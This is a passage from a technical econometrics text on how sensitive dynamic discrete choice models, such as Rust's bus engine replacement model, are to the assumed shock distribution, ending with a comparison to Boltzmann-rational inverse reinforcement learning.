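When the radius r is very small, the bounds are approximately the benchmark estimate plus or minus √(rs), where s is a measure of local sensitivity defined in Christensen and Connault (2023), *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"*. They compute s from the logit estimate alone, as twice the average of ι², where ι(ε) measures how the counterfactual responds to a little extra probability at ε after the model is refitted to the data.

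For example, the estimated running cost c of the two-state machine is 2.20. With the variance of the shock difference fixed, s is about 16, so at r = 0.01 the estimate can move by about 0.40 in either direction. Switching to normal shocks moved it by only 0.12, although they lie at the full distance r. Probit is therefore a weak robustness check, since other distributions at the same distance can move the estimate more than three times as far. If the owner replaced one low-wear machine in a hundred rather than one in ten, the estimate would be 4.60 and could move by about 1.2.

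The bounds widen with the square root of r, so they widen fastest at the first small departures from logit. According to the formula, the bounds at r = 0.01 are already a tenth as wide as those at r = 1. The formula also widens the bounds equally in both directions, which must become inaccurate as r grows if the counterfactual has a natural floor, as when a subsidy cannot do harm. Christensen and Connault therefore recommend solving the full problem.

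As r grows, the bounds on the counterfactual converge to the sharp bounds for an unrestricted distribution, provided that the benchmark has a positive density everywhere and some technical conditions hold. This is true even though every finite ball leaves out some distributions. One can therefore increase r from 0 to see how the answer changes from the logit result to the bounds with no distributional assumption.

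The bounds can converge quickly as r grows. In one example, the counterfactual is the probability that a shock falls below its own mean, which is one half under a normal benchmark and can be anything between 0 and 1 in general. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, the gap between the upper bound and 1 is approximately 2π exp(−2r − 1), which is about 0.04 at r = 2 and 0.006 at r = 3.

### A subsidy for bus maintenance

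Christensen and Connault applied the method to Rust's 1975 buses, keeping the 90 mileage bins, the discount factor of 0.9999 and a maintenance cost that rises linearly with mileage. They calculated how much a 10 per cent fall in maintenance costs would raise Zurcher's expected discounted utility, averaged over the mileages at which the buses are normally found. With Gumbel shocks, this welfare gain is 73.07 units, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.25 to 101.31.

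The exercise used probabilities from the fitted logit model in place of the raw frequencies because many bins contain no replacements. Logit therefore fits perfectly by construction, and the exercise measures only how much the answer depends on logit. It also dropped the 19 bins with replacement probabilities below 0.001 because they made the computation unstable. Dropping conditions can only widen the bounds.

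In their May 2021 working paper, Christensen and Connault report bounds of 44.6 and 105.4 at r = 0.01, which is about the distance between probit and logit. Allowing for shock distributions this close to the benchmark adds as much uncertainty as the limited number of buses does. The bounds widen quickly as r grows and settle by about r = 1, where the lower bound is close to zero and the upper bound is 160.5, roughly 220 per cent of the Gumbel estimate.

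The table gives the costs at which the lowest and highest welfare gains occur. The last two columns give the largest error in any choice probability if one kept those costs but went back to Gumbel shocks.

| Radius | Replacement cost | Maintenance cost parameter | Largest error, lowest gain | Largest error, highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 2.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 to 13.4 | 1.40 to 3.31 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
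| 0.1 | 4.4 to 16.1 | 0.38 to 4.37 | 0.033 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 3.2 to 17.2 | 0.09 to 5.04 | 0.044 | 0.346 |
| 10 | 3.1 to 17.6 | 0.09 to 5.33 | 0.049 | 0.461 |

At r = 0.01, the least favourable distributions of the shock difference look almost exactly logistic on a graph, and the correlation between the two shocks is about ±0.03. At r = 1, the distribution that gives the upper bound is much less like the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.62 between the shocks. A researcher might reasonably reject that distribution but would have no obvious grounds for rejecting those at r = 0.01.

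The error of 0.014 at r = 0.01 could be as large as the monthly replacement probability itself. Zurcher replaced the engines of the 1975 buses after 121,300 to 387,300 miles, or 39 to 125 months at 3,100 miles a month, so a typical monthly replacement probability is only about 0.01 or 0.02. The same error would be small for a choice that people make half the time.

The choice of divergence measure affects the bounds less than the radius does. Christensen and Connault repeated the analysis with a measure based on squared weights, and the bounds were between 4 per cent narrower and 1 per cent wider. A measure that penalizes large weights more heavily gave bounds 10 to 30 per cent narrower for radii up to 1.

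### Why the welfare gain is fragile

The upper bound on the welfare gain is more than twice the logit estimate, but Norets and Tang found that a change in monthly mileage had nearly the same effect on most replacement probabilities under any shock distribution F. Both results use Rust's model with a linear cost function, so the difference between them needs explaining.

With the 2021 working paper's figures, dividing the welfare gain by the maintenance cost parameter gives 31.9 for the logit estimate, 31.8 for the lower bound at r = 0.01, and 31.9 for the upper bounds at r = 0.01 and r = 1. The gain is almost exactly proportional to the cost parameter, and the shock distribution seems to affect the gain almost entirely through that parameter.

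To a first approximation, a small cost cut is worth what Zurcher would save by carrying on as before, because his current plan is already the best one at the old costs. That saving is 10 per cent of the maintenance cost, multiplied by the mileage on the buses and added up over future months. The mileage is in the records and is the same for every shock distribution that fits them, but the maintenance cost has to be inferred, and the inferred value depends heavily on the shock distribution.

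A ten per cent subsidy is therefore a different policy under each candidate distribution, because it takes 0.14 off a cost parameter of 1.40 but 0.33 off one of 3.31. If the government instead paid a known amount for every mile on the engine, the gain would be, to a first approximation, that amount multiplied by the recorded mileage, which does not depend on the shock distribution. The distribution would matter only for how Zurcher adjusts his replacements, which is a second-order effect for a small payment.

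#### The unit of measurement

The welfare gain is also measured in units of the shocks, whereas a choice probability has no unit. Christensen and Connault fix the unit by giving each shock the Gumbel variance, but that unit can be worth a different number of dollars if the shock distribution changes.

An engine for these buses cost $7,513, so with logit's replacement cost of 10.2 units, one unit is worth $736 and the gain of 73.07 units is about $54,000 per bus. This is the present value of saving about $5.40 a month for ever, and it is so large because the discount factor is 0.9999. Converted in the same way, the two extreme cases at r = 0.01 give about $46,000 and $59,000. These are 15 per cent below and 10 per cent above the logit estimate, compared with 39 per cent below and 44 per cent above in shock units. Another distribution in the ball could give a dollar gain outside this range,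 because its ratio of gain to replacement cost could be more extreme.

Converting to dollars helps less when the ball is larger. At r = 1 it gives roughly $7,000 and $70,000. The lower figure comes from a distribution under which mileage hardly raises costs. Replacement still becomes more common with mileage because F rises so steeply over the relevant range that a tiny difference in value has a large effect on choices. In the two-state machine with a zero median, the ratio of the two costs stayed within narrow limits for any F. But one of the machine's choice probabilities was one half, whereas bus engines are replaced so rarely that the records barely restrict the centre of the distribution.

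#### Why the replacement probabilities hold still

Norets and Tang's experiment examined the effect of a known change in monthly mileage on a probability. Suppose a candidate model doubles both the costs and the spread of the shocks. The mileage change then moves the value gaps twice as far, but the gaps at neighbouring mileages are also twice as far apart, so the new gaps fall between the same observed ones and the predicted probabilities hardly change. By this argument, the replacement probabilities under a 10 per cent cut in maintenance costs should also be fairly stable, even though the welfare gain is not.

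This works only where the records cover both sides of the new value gap, so it fails in the top few mileage bins. A prediction is therefore safest if it has no unit and if behaviour under the new policy resembles behaviour already recorded. Estimates of the size of a welfare gain are less safe because they have a unit, as are forecasts for policies far outside past experience.

### The marital college premium

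The sign of an effect doesn't depend on the unit, but it can also be fragile. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss estimated in 2017 how much education improves American women's prospects in the marriage market. In their model, each woman either stays single or marries a man from one of five education groups, and her six options have independent Gumbel shocks. The "marital college premium" is the difference in expected utility from this choice between women with different amounts of education. With Gumbel shocks, it is the difference between two log-sums.

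Among white women born between 1941 and 1968, the logit estimate of the marital premium for a college degree over some college was significantly negative for the early cohorts and significantly positive for the late ones. Chiappori and his co-authors took this as evidence that the marital return to education had risen.

Christensen and Connault applied their method to each of the 28 cohorts. At r = 0.01, the estimated bounds on the premium lay on either side of zero in every cohort, so even its sign was uncertain. The least favourable distributions were again almost indistinguishable from the benchmark. The largest correlation between any two shocks averaged about −0.015 across cohorts, and going back to Gumbel shocks would have changed the marriage probabilities by about 0.01.

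When they held the women's preferences at the logit estimates and varied only the shock distribution, the bounds even at r = 100 were only about as wide as the full bounds at r = 0.01. In the full analysis, changing the distribution also changes which preferences fit the marriage records, and this accounts for most of the width of the bounds.

For each pair of education groups, the marriage model has ten unknown preferences and ten marriage probabilities to fit, so any shock distribution can reproduce the records exactly with its own set of preferences. The model has no restriction like the bus model's straight-line costs to rule out preferences that differ greatly from the logit ones. Even the sign of the premium could change, because the premium is a small difference between two large quantities.

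#### What exchangeability adds

One can restrict the shock distribution instead of restricting preferences. Christensen and Connault imposed a form of exchangeability in which the six options are arranged in a circle and the joint distribution of the shocks must stay the same when the circle is rotated or reversed. They could not impose full exchangeability because six options have 720 orderings, which made the computation too heavy.

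In the 2021 working paper, this restriction narrowed the bounds by about 67 per cent for radii up to 1 and by about 53 per cent at r = 10. With the restriction, the bounds at r = 0.01 were significantly negative for early cohorts and significantly positive for later ones, which supports the original finding. At r = 0.1 they still included zero in every cohort. The support at r = 0.01 is also not very firm, because more conservative confidence intervals include zero in every cohort.

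Exchangeability requires a woman's shock to marrying a college graduate to have the same spread as her shock to marrying a high-school dropout, and the same correlation with her shock to staying single. This is weaker than independence, but someone who doubts that six Gumbel draws describe people's feelings about potential spouses might doubt exchangeability too.

In 2021, Christensen and Connault noted that the lower bounds rose across cohorts while the upper bounds stayed flat, and saw this as weaker but more robust evidence of rising returns. In the 2022 version, they were more cautious and wrote that, once the Gumbel assumption was relaxed slightly, it seemed impossible to say whether the premium had gone up or down. The later reading is safer because the lower bound can rise even if the premium falls from near the top of its range to near the bottom.

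### Shocks that persist

Christensen and Connault vary the shape of the shock distribution but still assume that shocks do not carry over from month to month, an assumption Rust's test rejected for the newer buses. Their supplement lets the distribution differ across observed states. Each mileage can have its own distribution within its own ball, but all the balls are around the same benchmark, which limits how much the distributions can differ.

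Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, relaxes the assumption about how an unobserved factor, such as a chronic engine fault, persists from one period to the next. Researchers usually assume that such a factor follows an autoregressive process, in which next period's value is a fixed fraction of this period's plus random noise. Chen keeps the long-run frequency of each value but allows any pattern of movement between values within a Kullback–Leibler ball around the assumed process. For example, bad faults could last longer than the process implies and minor ones could clear up sooner, as long as each type is as common overall as before.

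Chen puts the ball around the joint distribution of the factor's values in this period and the next, and requires the factor to have the same unchanged distribution in each period. This makes the search a version of the optimal transport problem, which is to find the best way to pair two given distributions. A standard algorithm solves it quickly by adjusting the pairing to fit each distribution in turn. Because the requirement covers every possible value of the factor, the dual problem still has infinitely many unknowns, unlike Christensen and Connault's.

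In one application, to new cars in the United Kingdom, Germany and France, buyers decide whether to buy now or wait, and the unobserved factor reflects car characteristics missing from the data. The price elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a 1 per cent change in price, differs from its benchmark by at most 6.20 per cent in France and 15.24 per cent in Germany. Chen also calculates the consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers in money, from an additional $3,000 subsidy for electric vehicles. This changes by up to 24.73 per cent in France, 25.17 per cent in the United Kingdom and 102.75 per cent in Germany.

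The lowest surplus for any distribution in the ball is $309 million in Germany, $1,243 million in France and $2,584 million in the United Kingdom, so the subsidy benefits buyers in all three countries. Since the German surplus stays positive, its largest deviation must be upwards, to about double the benchmark.

As in the bus results, a welfare effect in the car results is more fragile than a measure of behaviour. A likely reason is that the benefit depends on how many people will buy electric cars in future years, and the assumed persistence affects that forecast. The unit and an unknown policy can't explain the fragility here, because the surplus is in dollars and the subsidy has a known size.

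Measures of behaviour can be fragile too. Chen's other application concerns New York taxi drivers who decide when to stop work, with an unobserved and persistent shock to the supply of drivers. The Frisch elasticity, which measures how much more people work in response to a temporary rise in pay, moves by up to 76.83 per cent for weekday drivers and 42.84 per cent for weekend drivers. Like a choice probability, the elasticity has no unit, but it depends on how drivers weigh working now against working later, and that comparison changes with how long they expect current conditions to last.

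## When can data recover the shock distribution itself?

Rust groups the Madison buses' mileage into 90 bins, so even unlimited data would reveal the shock distribution F at no more than 90 points. The gaps between those points would leave a range of possible costs. Mileage is continuous, so with exact odometer readings and enough buses, the replacement probability would take every value between its lowest and highest, which could fill those gaps.

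Values outside that range would stay unknown. If the probability of replacement ran from 0.001 for a new engine to 0.05 for the oldest, we could at best recover F from the records up to its fifth percentile, but not its median or upper tail.

Continuous states are also not enough by themselves. In *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables*, Le-Yu Chen (2017; not the Chen who studied persistent shocks) points out that even with continuous states, two different shock distributions can explain the same choices, each with its own payoffs. A choice probability gives the height of F at some value gap, but not the size of the gap. To trace out F, the researcher also has to know how much the gap changes from one observation to the next, which requires a restriction on payoffs.

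### Moving a payoff by a known amount

Suppose a dealer randomly hands out vouchers towards the cost of a replacement. Each is valid for one month, and this month's voucher doesn't help predict next month's. A voucher worth s then raises the payoff of replacing by s without changing the continuation values, so the probability of replacement is F(δ(x) + s).

For the low-wear machine whose owner replaces it with probability 0.1, the logistic value gap is −2.20. If F is logistic, increasing the voucher from 0 to 2.20 units raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and the researcher observes all of F between those two probabilities. Vouchers worth up to 4.39 units would extend the curve to 0.9. Observing F below 0.1 would require a random surcharge. Because the vouchers are in dollars, F is also measured in dollars, and the unit doesn't have to be fixed by convention.

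Chen proves that data can recover the shock distribution if the researcher knows the form of one option's payoff and the discount factor β, and if the data include suitable continuous variables. These variables must shift the payoffs of particular options, vary widely enough, and not help predict the future once the other observed states are given. Researchers can test the last condition because the records contain both this period's variables and next period's. The result covers problems with no final period and with more than two options.

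A one-off discount meets these conditions, and so might the weather on the day a commuter chooses between driving and cycling. Mileage does not, because next month's mileage depends on this month's. Engine prices may not either, since a high price this month usually means a high price next month. They also hardly changed in Rust's records.

The shock distribution F can also be recovered in some problems with a last period. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a 2010 result by Aguirregabiria for two-option problems with a finite horizon. It requires a "special regressor", an observed variable that is added to the payoff. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the value gap equals the difference in flow utility, and the special regressor traces out F as a voucher would. The researcher can then compute the value of reaching the last period and work backwards one period at a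 time.

Retirement with a compulsory leaving age might fit because it has a last period, whereas Zurcher's garage has no last month. Even for retirement, the evidence on F comes from people who are still working just before the limit. There may be few of them, and if they enjoy their work more than those who left early, their shocks may not be representative of everyone else's.

### A recursive equation for the quantile function

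Buchholz and colleagues assume that each flow utility is a weighted sum of known functions of the state, with unknown weights θ. They also assume that the discount factor β is known, that the shocks are independent of the state, and that the state varies continuously enough for the choice probability to cover an interval. With these assumptions, they need neither a last period nor a variable that doesn't affect the future.

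Their equation starts from Q, the quantile function of F, because the value gap at state x is Q(p(x)). That gap depends on future payoffs, which include future shocks. Let

A(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q(τ) dτ,

which is the total of the shock differences η = ε₀ − ε₁ over all the draws that lead to a replacement. An owner who replaces receives ε₁, which is ε₀ − η, so the freedom to choose changes the average shock received in a month by −A(p). Adding this up over future months and comparing replacing with keeping gives

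Q(p(x)) = φ(x)·θ − Σ_{s≥1} β^s { E[A(p(x_s)) | x, replace] − E[A(p(x_s)) | x, keep] },

where x_s is the state s months ahead. φ(x) collects the known functions in the payoffs, now and in later months, and compares their discounted totals after replacing and after keeping. The researcher can compute it from the recorded choices and transitions without knowing F.

Q stands on both sides, at today's probability on the left and inside A at future probabilities on the right. Averaging over all states with the same choice probability turns this into an equation in p alone:

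Q(p) = z(p)·θ + β ∫ Q(τ) Π(τ, p) dτ.

Here z(p) is the average of φ, and Π(τ, p) measures how much more often future choice probabilities fall below τ after replacing than after keeping, with later months discounted. The researcher can solve the equation by iteration, as with Bellman's equation.

The data do not show Q below the lowest observed probability, but that part of Q adds the same amount to A(p) in every state, so it cancels when the researcher compares replacing with keeping. The method therefore recovers Q over the observed range without assuming anything about the tails beyond it.

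The repeated calculation is sure to converge only if β is far enough below 1. Buchholz and colleagues report no trouble at β = 0.99, but Rust used 0.9999.

#### From the equation to the weights

Because the equation is linear, its solution has the form Q(p) = B(p)·θ, with one computable curve in B for each unknown weight. Putting this back into the first equation turns the dynamic problem into a static one,

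p(x) = F(m(x)·θ),

where m(x) is φ(x) with a correction for future shocks. Two states with the same choice probability must have the same m(x)·θ, whatever F is. Suppose owners replace a machine with high mileage and few hours of idling as often as one with lower mileage and more idling. After the correction for the future, the comparison shows how many miles are as bad as an hour of idling. Enough comparisons of this kind determine θ up to scale, and θ and B together give Q.

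The estimator follows the same steps, smoothing the records to estimate choice probabilities and transitions, computing φ, and solving for B by iteration. It then finds the average slope of the choice probability with respect to m. If p = F(m·θ), that slope is proportional to θ at every point, so its average gives the weights without requiring F to be known. As the sample grows, the estimated weights converge as fast as ordinary estimates, but the estimate of Q converges more slowly.

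The method needs to compare states that have the same choice probability but different m. This rules out a bus model in which costs depend on both mileage and mileage squared, because each probability occurs at only one mileage. A straight-line cost curve should avoid this problem, since it has a single weight, which can serve as the unit. The method cannot recover the replacement cost in either case, because raising that cost by one unit has the same effect as adding one unit to every draw of η. Assuming that the shocks average zero would separate the two only if the data identified all of F, since an average depends on both tails.

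The identification argument in the 2019 draft by Buchholz and colleagues compares states that have equal choice probabilities but different m. The draft's estimator, as written, computes m from the choice probability alone, so it gives these states equal m and removes the differences the argument uses.

#### The simulations

The draft tests the estimator on simulated owners whose machines have two measures of wear. Both grow until the owner replaces the machine, both have a true weight of 0.5, and β is 0.9. The table gives the average estimates over 150 samples of 4,000 observations, for extreme-value shocks and for two bimodal distributions.

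| True shocks | New estimator: weights | New estimator: ratio | Logit: weights | Logit: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value | 0.495, 0.498 | 0.99 | 0.502, 0.502 | 1.00 |
| Two peaks, first version | 0.498, 0.491 | 1.01 | 0.215, 0.193 | 1.11 |
| Two peaks, second version | 0.497, 0.492 | 1.01 | 0.226, 0.188 | 1.20 |

Logit's weights are less than half their true size, mostly because logit measures them relative to the spread of the shocks. The first two-peaked distribution has a standard deviation of about 4.7, several times that of the logit shocks. The new estimator was given the true overall size of the two weights. The ratio of the weights doesn't depend on units, and logit's estimates of it are 11 and 20 per cent too high.

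The new estimator's ratio is right on average but imprecise. Its weights vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and since their overall size is fixed, one rises when the other falls. In a single sample of 4,000 observations, the ratio is typically off by about 30 per cent, so logit's biased ratio would often be closer to the truth. A larger sample would shrink this error but not remove logit's bias. The simulations also use only equal weights, so they do not test whether the estimator can recover unequal ones, which matters given the gap in the argument.

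In an earlier draft from 2018, Buchholz and colleagues used the approach to model the labour supply of New York taxi drivers. A driver's hours and takings so far vary almost continuously, so this setting suits the method better than one with 90 mileage bins.

### Decisions that come with an amount

Some data record both a discrete choice and a continuous one, such as whether a firm runs a plant in a given month and how much it produces. Blevins (2014), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic decision processes with discrete and continuous choices*, gives conditions under which such data determine both the payoffs and the shock distributions.

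The argument depends on the order of events within a month. The firm first sees the shocks to running and idling the plant and decides whether to run it. It learns that month's shock to the cost of production only after this decision, and then chooses how much to produce. Blevins assumes that output always rises when production becomes cheaper, so ranking plants in the same observed state by output also ranks them by how favourable their cost shocks were.

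Output alone is not enough to recover the distribution of the shocks to running and idling. To recover it, Blevins still relies on observed states that vary continuously and on exclusion restrictions, which keep certain states out of certain payoffs. Under these assumptions, the shock distribution may depend on some of the states. Blevins also fixes only the level of the payoffs, which is a weaker assumption than the usual one that one option's payoff is zero in every state.

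Blevins also applies the model to a water utility that chooses between a flat charge and metered pricing, and then sets the price. The assumed order in which the utility learns its shocks is plausible there, because switching to meters is a large step and the cost of pumping water can still change afterwards. Aguirregabiria and colleagues call it arguably strong to assume that the firm learns its shocks in this order and that the two kinds of shock are independent given the state.

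It is much less plausible for someone who decides both whether to work and how much to spend, since people who especially want to spend this year may take a job because of it. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) allows both choices to respond to the same spending shock and uses last year's job status to separate them. If changing status is costly, last year's status affects whether someone works now. But last year's status should have no direct effect on this year's spending, given this year's status, wealth and lasting personal traits. Comparing people who did and did not work last year then gives two equations for two unknown functions, spending when working and spending when not working.

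Bruneel-Zupanc assumes that the shocks to working and not working add to the payoff, can take any value, and are independent of the spending shock and of last year's status. The distribution of these shocks remains unidentified. The method can still determine how payoffs depend on spending, because it infers this from how much people spend, not how often they work. Forecasting how many people would stop working after a tax change would require that distribution.

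The method can also test the order of events that Blevins assumes. If people choose whether to work before they learn their spending shock, the probability of working should be the same at every value of that shock. But the method requires a real choice of amount under both options, so it would not work for Blevins's plant, which produces nothing when idle, whatever its costs.

### Modelling the shocks as a mixture

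When the states are few or the conditions for recovering F look doubtful, a researcher can still let F take a flexible shape. Norets and Shimizu's mixtures of Gumbel distributions do this while keeping much of logit's convenience. Suppose the month is of type k with probability ω_k. In such a month the shock to option d is a standard Gumbel draw multiplied by σ_k and shifted by μ_dk. The probability of replacing is then

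p = Σ_k ω_k Λ((δ + μ_1k − μ_0k)/σ_k),

where Λ is the logistic curve. The expected value before seeing the shocks is a similar average of log-sums,

V̄ = Σ_k ω_k σ_k ln(e^((v₀ + μ_0k)/σ_k) + e^((v₁ + μ_1k)/σ_k)).

The computer still doesn't have to approximate any integrals. Norets and Shimizu use a variant that sets one option's shock to zero, which leaves one fewer shock to model. This variant also has exact formulas.

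A mixture can describe a garage with two kinds of month. In nine months out of ten, replacing an engine is worth 4 units less than keeping it, and in the tenth a breakdown makes it worth 1 unit more. The monthly probability of replacement is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.731, or 0.089, and more than four-fifths of replacements follow a breakdown. Inverting 0.089 with logit gives a value gap of −2.3, but the true average gap is −3.5, or −2.7 after rescaling the shocks to the variance that logit assumes.

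The number of components is unknown, and adding more always allows a closer fit. A component can also shrink to a spike around a single value, which makes the fit look infinitely good. Norets and Shimizu prevent both problems with a prior that penalises extra components and makes very small spreads unlikely. Their algorithm adds or removes components as it runs, so the results reflect the uncertainty about how many there are.

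In the simulated model of medical care, the true shocks came from two components, and the most probable number of components was also two. But the standard 95% posterior interval for free doctor visits, 1.28 to 2.18 visits, fell just below the true figure of 2.31. Only the wider interval for the identified set contained it. Moderate changes to the prior had little effect on the results.

With finitely many states, more data would not make the mixture an estimate of the true F, because the posterior concentrates on the identified set, as it did for the simulated buses. Norets and Shimizu prove this in general. Their formulas also hold for continuous states, but they have not yet found a fast and accurate way to compute the slopes the algorithm needs in that case.

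### Can the data reject the Gumbel assumption?

Testing F requires more equations than unknowns, so it also requires restricting costs. If the cost curve in the bus model is a straight line, there are 90 probabilities and only two unknown costs, which leaves 88 restrictions to test.

In the example of second-hand machines, one such restriction is that running costs rise in proportion to wear. Owners would then replace 25.0 per cent of half-worn machines if F is logistic and 26.1 per cent if F is normal. Even with the probabilities for fresh and fully worn machines known exactly, a standard 5 per cent test would need about 13,000 half-worn machines to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the two. If F had two peaks and the true figure were 15 per cent, about 130 machines would be enough.

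A rejection would not show which assumption had failed. If costs rose slowly at first and then quickly, the figure for half-worn machines would also be below 25 per cent, even with Gumbel shocks. Vouchers of known value would avoid this problem, because the researcher would know how far each one moves the value gap.

Zurcher replaced so few engines in any month that his records provide information mainly about the lower tail of F. The test by Larsen and colleagues, which did not reject extreme-value shocks in most versions of the bus model, could therefore detect a tail of the wrong shape but provided little evidence about the middle of the distribution.

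Estimating Q from continuous states would allow a more informative check. If F is logistic, the plot of Q(p) against the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a straight line, whatever the unit or the replacement cost. If F is normal, the plot is curved, and is about a quarter steeper between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 than between 0.001 and 0.01. Detecting this curvature would require precise estimates of the probabilities of very rare events.

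Researchers often use the spare restrictions to estimate something other than F. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use them to find β. They show that if payoffs rise with a state variable, or rise at a decreasing rate, β must satisfy polynomial inequalities. If payoffs double when the relevant state variables double, β must satisfy polynomial equations instead. Their method does not require fixing the payoff of any option beforehand, but it does require a known shock distribution to convert choice probabilities into the value of being free to choose.

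They apply the method to farmers in Story County, Iowa, who chose their crops each year from 2012 to 2023. For those who planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability puts the discount factor β between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies set β between 0.9 and 0.99, so these farmers look unusually impatient. The assumed shock distribution may account for part of the gap. In Norets and Tang's simulated bus data, every discount factor fitted the choices once the shock distribution F was unrestricted.

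## Is Boltzmann rationality in reward learning the same assumption?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function (the machine-learning name for flow utilities) from behaviour. It is useful when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Few drivers could give a formula for a good route, but the routes they take show how they weigh distance against traffic, hills and scenery. Rawat and Rust describe a model built on Google Maps data that learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

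Drivers in the same situation don't always make the same choice, any more than Zurcher did, so the method needs a model of the randomness. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which economists write as v_a(s), and σ is the temperature. As σ falls towards zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and as it grows, the agent chooses almost at random. With σ = 1 this is the logit formula. Whether the underlying assumption also matches Rust's model depends on how Q accounts for the future, and researchers use two versions of Q.

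### A bonus for randomness

In the maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, the agent receives an extra payoff of σH each period, where H = −Σ_a π_a ln π_a is the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With two actions, it ranges from 0 when the agent is certain to take one of them to ln 2 when both are equally likely.

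In each state the agent picks probabilities that maximize Σ_a π_a Q_a + σH. Setting the derivative with respect to π_a to zero, with a multiplier κ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

Q_a − σ ln π_a − σ − κ = 0,

so π_a is proportional to exp(Q_a/σ), which is the Boltzmann rule. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the value of the state,

V(s) = σ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

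and Q(s, a) is the reward plus β times the expected V of the next state. This is the log-sum formula and the Bellman equation of Rust's model, with σ as the scale of the Gumbel shocks.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a full proof that if the shocks average zero, the same rewards and discount factor produce the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of recorded states and actions in both models. We therefore can't tell from records of behaviour whether an agent sees Gumbel shocks or enjoys randomizing. The two models agree because the entropy of the choice probabilities equals the average shock of the chosen option. For example, if an owner replaces a machine with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.325. An owner who sees Gumbel shocks and chooses with the same probabilities gains an average of 0.325 units a period from the shocks.

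The known limits of Rust's model therefore also apply to Boltzmann rationality. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) fixes the temperature at 1 because the data cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards, just as Rust fixed the variance of the shocks. The transformation that changes flow utilities without changing behaviour is called potential shaping in machine learning.

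### Exponentials of optimal values

The other version applies the Boltzmann rule to Q*, the optimal values of an agent who never chooses randomly. Q* solves the Bellman equation without shocks. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used this version in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) use the name Boltzmann rationality only for this version and list maximum causal entropy as a separate model.

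An agent of this kind chooses at random today but values the future as if it will choose perfectly from tomorrow on. For the machine with two states of wear and σ = 1, both versions give the same value gaps from the owner's replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so both give a running cost c of 2.20.

The two models differ in how much better it is to start the next period with a fresh machine than with a worn one. An owner who expects Gumbel shocks can wait for a good moment to replace a worn machine, so a fresh one is better by only 1.61 units. An owner who expects to choose perfectly, with no shocks, values the advantage at 2.20. The inferred replacement cost R is 2.20 plus 0.9 times this advantage.

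Alternatively, the owner may make mistakes and know it. The value of the next state is then the average of the Qs, weighted by the probability of choosing each action, with no bonus.

| What the owner expects next period | Advantage of a fresh machine | R | R/c | Running cost if a replacement costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel shocks | 1.61 | 3.65 | 1.66 | $6,030 |
| Occasional mistakes | 1.98 | 3.98 | 1.81 | $5,520 |
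| Perfect choices | 2.20 | 4.17 | 1.90 | $5,260 |

Every shock distribution F with a median of zero gives an R/c strictly between 1.45 and 1.81, so none could produce the ratios in the last two rows. Changing the shape of F therefore can't reproduce the effect of unanticipated randomness, which is a different assumption about foresight. All three models fit the choices, but an owner's accounts that recorded both costs could be used to distinguish them.

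The same rewards also lead to different forecasts. With c = 2.20 and R = 3.65, Gumbel shocks give replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, while the rule based on optimal values gives 0.13 and 0.57. The two rules give the same probabilities if future choices don't depend on today's action, or if β is 0.

The gap between them can be larger when actions lead to different numbers of later options. Suppose the left turn at a fork leads to one road home, and the right turn leads to a second fork with two roads home. All three routes have the same total reward, and there is no discounting. Under the rule based on optimal values, half the drivers turn left and a quarter take each of the other roads. Maximum causal entropy adds ln 2 to the value of turning right, so a third of the drivers take each road. Rawat and Rust treat the first rule's tilt towards the road with fewer branches as a defect,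 known as label bias. But if the two right-hand roads are nearly the same road, the even split repeats the mistake logit makes with the red and blue buses.

### Tastes or mistakes

Economists usually interpret the randomness as taste, so they take the entropy term to represent payoffs that the researcher doesn't see. Machine learning researchers often interpret the randomness as error. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which matters because people often fail to choose the best action in complex tasks.

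Treating the randomness as error fits the model's choice probabilities but not its continuation values. In the low-wear state, an owner who sometimes replaces the machine by mistake loses 0.1 × 2.20 = 0.22 units a period compared with always keeping it. The maximum causal entropy model adds a bonus of 0.325, for a net gain of 0.11, so future mistakes raise the continuation value. For someone who believes the randomness is error, one of the other two rows of the table is more appropriate.

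Rawat and Rust also question the literal reading of the bonus, since it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They point to an alternative by Matějka and McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort and entropy measures how much. People who gather information optimally then choose by a logit-type rule, and their errors are reasonable given the effort they put into learning. But that result covers a single decision, and in a sequence the agent's beliefs would become part of the state and change as it learned.

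The interpretation determines what the recovered reward can be used for. Suppose the machine's owner lets a program make the decisions, and the program maximizes the recovered reward but cannot see any shocks. The program keeps every fresh machine and replaces every worn one.

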